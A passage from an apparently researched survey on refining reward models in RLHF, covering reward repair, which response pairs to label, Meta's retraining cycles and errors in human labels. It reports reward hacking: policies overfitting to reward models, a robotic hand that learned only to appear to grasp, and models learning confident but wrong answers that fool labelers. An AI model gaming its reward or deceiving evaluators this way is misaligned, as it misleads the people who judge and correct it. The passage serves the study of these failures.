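The λ₁ term discourages changes to the reward where the proxy agreed with people, while the λ₂ term matters where the proxy disagreed with them. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run where a car blocks a highway on-ramp and 7 to a run of ordinary driving, but people prefer the ordinary driving. Either raising the 7 or lowering the 10 could correct the ranking. Because the λ₂ term penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward, the method mostly lowers the 10. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, a common cause of reward hacking. Both λ's shrink over the rounds, so the method can eventually make other corrections.

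Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof uses regret, the reward a run's actions lose compared with optimal ones. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no reference run can have lower regret. If the repaired reward agrees with every label, people never preferred a reference run to one of the trained policy's runs. The trained policy's true regret therefore can't be higher on average than the reference policy's.

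The theorem relies on strong assumptions. People must judge regret without error and compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and training must find the optimal policy for the repaired reward. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will be much better than the reference. The team also proved a limit on the total reward lost during learning, but only for a variant with extra exploration, which they did not test.

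The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks from earlier work on reward hacking, with simulated labels and three random seeds. In all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Without the two penalty terms, the results were worse and less stable. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair was incomplete. Real labelers might also struggle to compare whole runs, which lasted up to 5,760 steps.

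### Which responses to label

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that the most useful pairs to label are near-ties, whose responses have almost equal rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people choose one response with probability p, a label's information about the gap between the two scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.05 when people choose the same response 95% of the time.

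Labeling only pairs with similar scores, however, may miss a reward model's most harmful errors. If the model scores a flashy but empty answer three points above a plain one, that pair won't be labeled. Developers are more likely to find such errors by labeling some of the highest-scoring responses, as they would when testing the model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs from the current policy with pairs selected in two steps. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain of its answer, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

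Selecting the pairs did help in some unstable runs. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness comparisons labeled by one of the AI judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs (standard deviation 15.9) but held steady with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI judges as labelers. They also trained the policies directly on the comparisons, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

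The timing of labels limits which methods developers can use to choose response pairs for labeling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) updates its estimates of response quality as labels arrive and uses those estimates to choose the next pairs. But *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that developers often send comparisons to labelers in large batches, so they must choose all the pairs in advance.

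*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that labelers who see only responses from the current policy may never see the best kind if the policy almost never writes it. Developers can add responses from other models or have people rewrite poor ones. A sensible default is to label mostly random pairs from the current policy, plus some high-scoring responses and some from other sources.

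### How developers refresh reward models

Developers have collected new labels and retrained reward models in rounds for years. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported collecting more than a million human preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the chat model improved, labelers found it much harder to choose between its responses, and the share of pairs they rated as nearly equal rose sharply.

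This makes later rounds more expensive. If people prefer the better of two responses 75% of the time, about a dozen independent judgments are enough to show which is better with 95% confidence. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes nearly 400. Each label on a near-tie may give the developer more information about the size of the gap, but the gap is so small that the ranking remains uncertain.

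*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates to preference data and reward models as normal in production. The most detailed recent account, also from Meta, is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It covers 15 versions, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collected conversations with the latest version, had annotators compare responses, trained reward models on the updated data and trained the next version.

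To keep the data varied, Meta removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3% of conversations. It also filtered response pairs by differences in length and emoji count to make the reward model less likely to learn those shortcuts.

Even regularly retrained reward models overestimated progress. Before the public launch, they scored each new version's responses above the previous version's 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, while people preferred the new responses only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. After the launch, seven of eight new versions increased user engagement in A/B tests.

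Version 12 was the exception. Its win rate under the reward model was 70.7% on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the version had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and try to keep the reward model's win rate near 60% and always below 65%. This in effect limits how far Meta's policy can move before the next round of labels.

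Some developers don't collect new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model trained without new human annotation, using a public reward model, public prompts and a length penalty. The developers tracked reward-model scores on prompts outside the training set. Training without new labels saves money, but these scores don't measure whether people would agree with the reward model about the new policy's responses.

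### Mistakes in the labels

Relabeling brings the reward model closer to the labelers' choices, which may be wrong. Gao and colleagues distinguish this problem from the overoptimization they measured. They mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people judging it rewarded what looked like success.

Suppose a careful answer has a true reward of 2, and labelers rate it accurately. A confident but wrong answer has a true reward of 0, but labelers think it deserves 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they will choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. A reward model trained on little data might score the two answers equally. After several rounds of new labels, it will learn to score the wrong answer one point higher. Its scores will then predict the labelers' choices better but be further from the true reward, and the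 policy will learn to write confident but wrong answers more often.

When labelers can't tell which of two answers is more accurate, they may choose the longer or more confident one. Near-ties may make this failure more common. Experiments with simulated labelers can't show it.

Labelers can also unintentionally favor a fault when it appears in otherwise good answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that five rounds of relabeling reduced such a fault but also lowered response quality.

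To correct mistakes of this kind, the developer has to change how people judge the responses, for example by giving them more time or a way to check facts. If the same people judge similar answers in the same way, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the new labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods for choosing the annotators whose expertise would be most useful.
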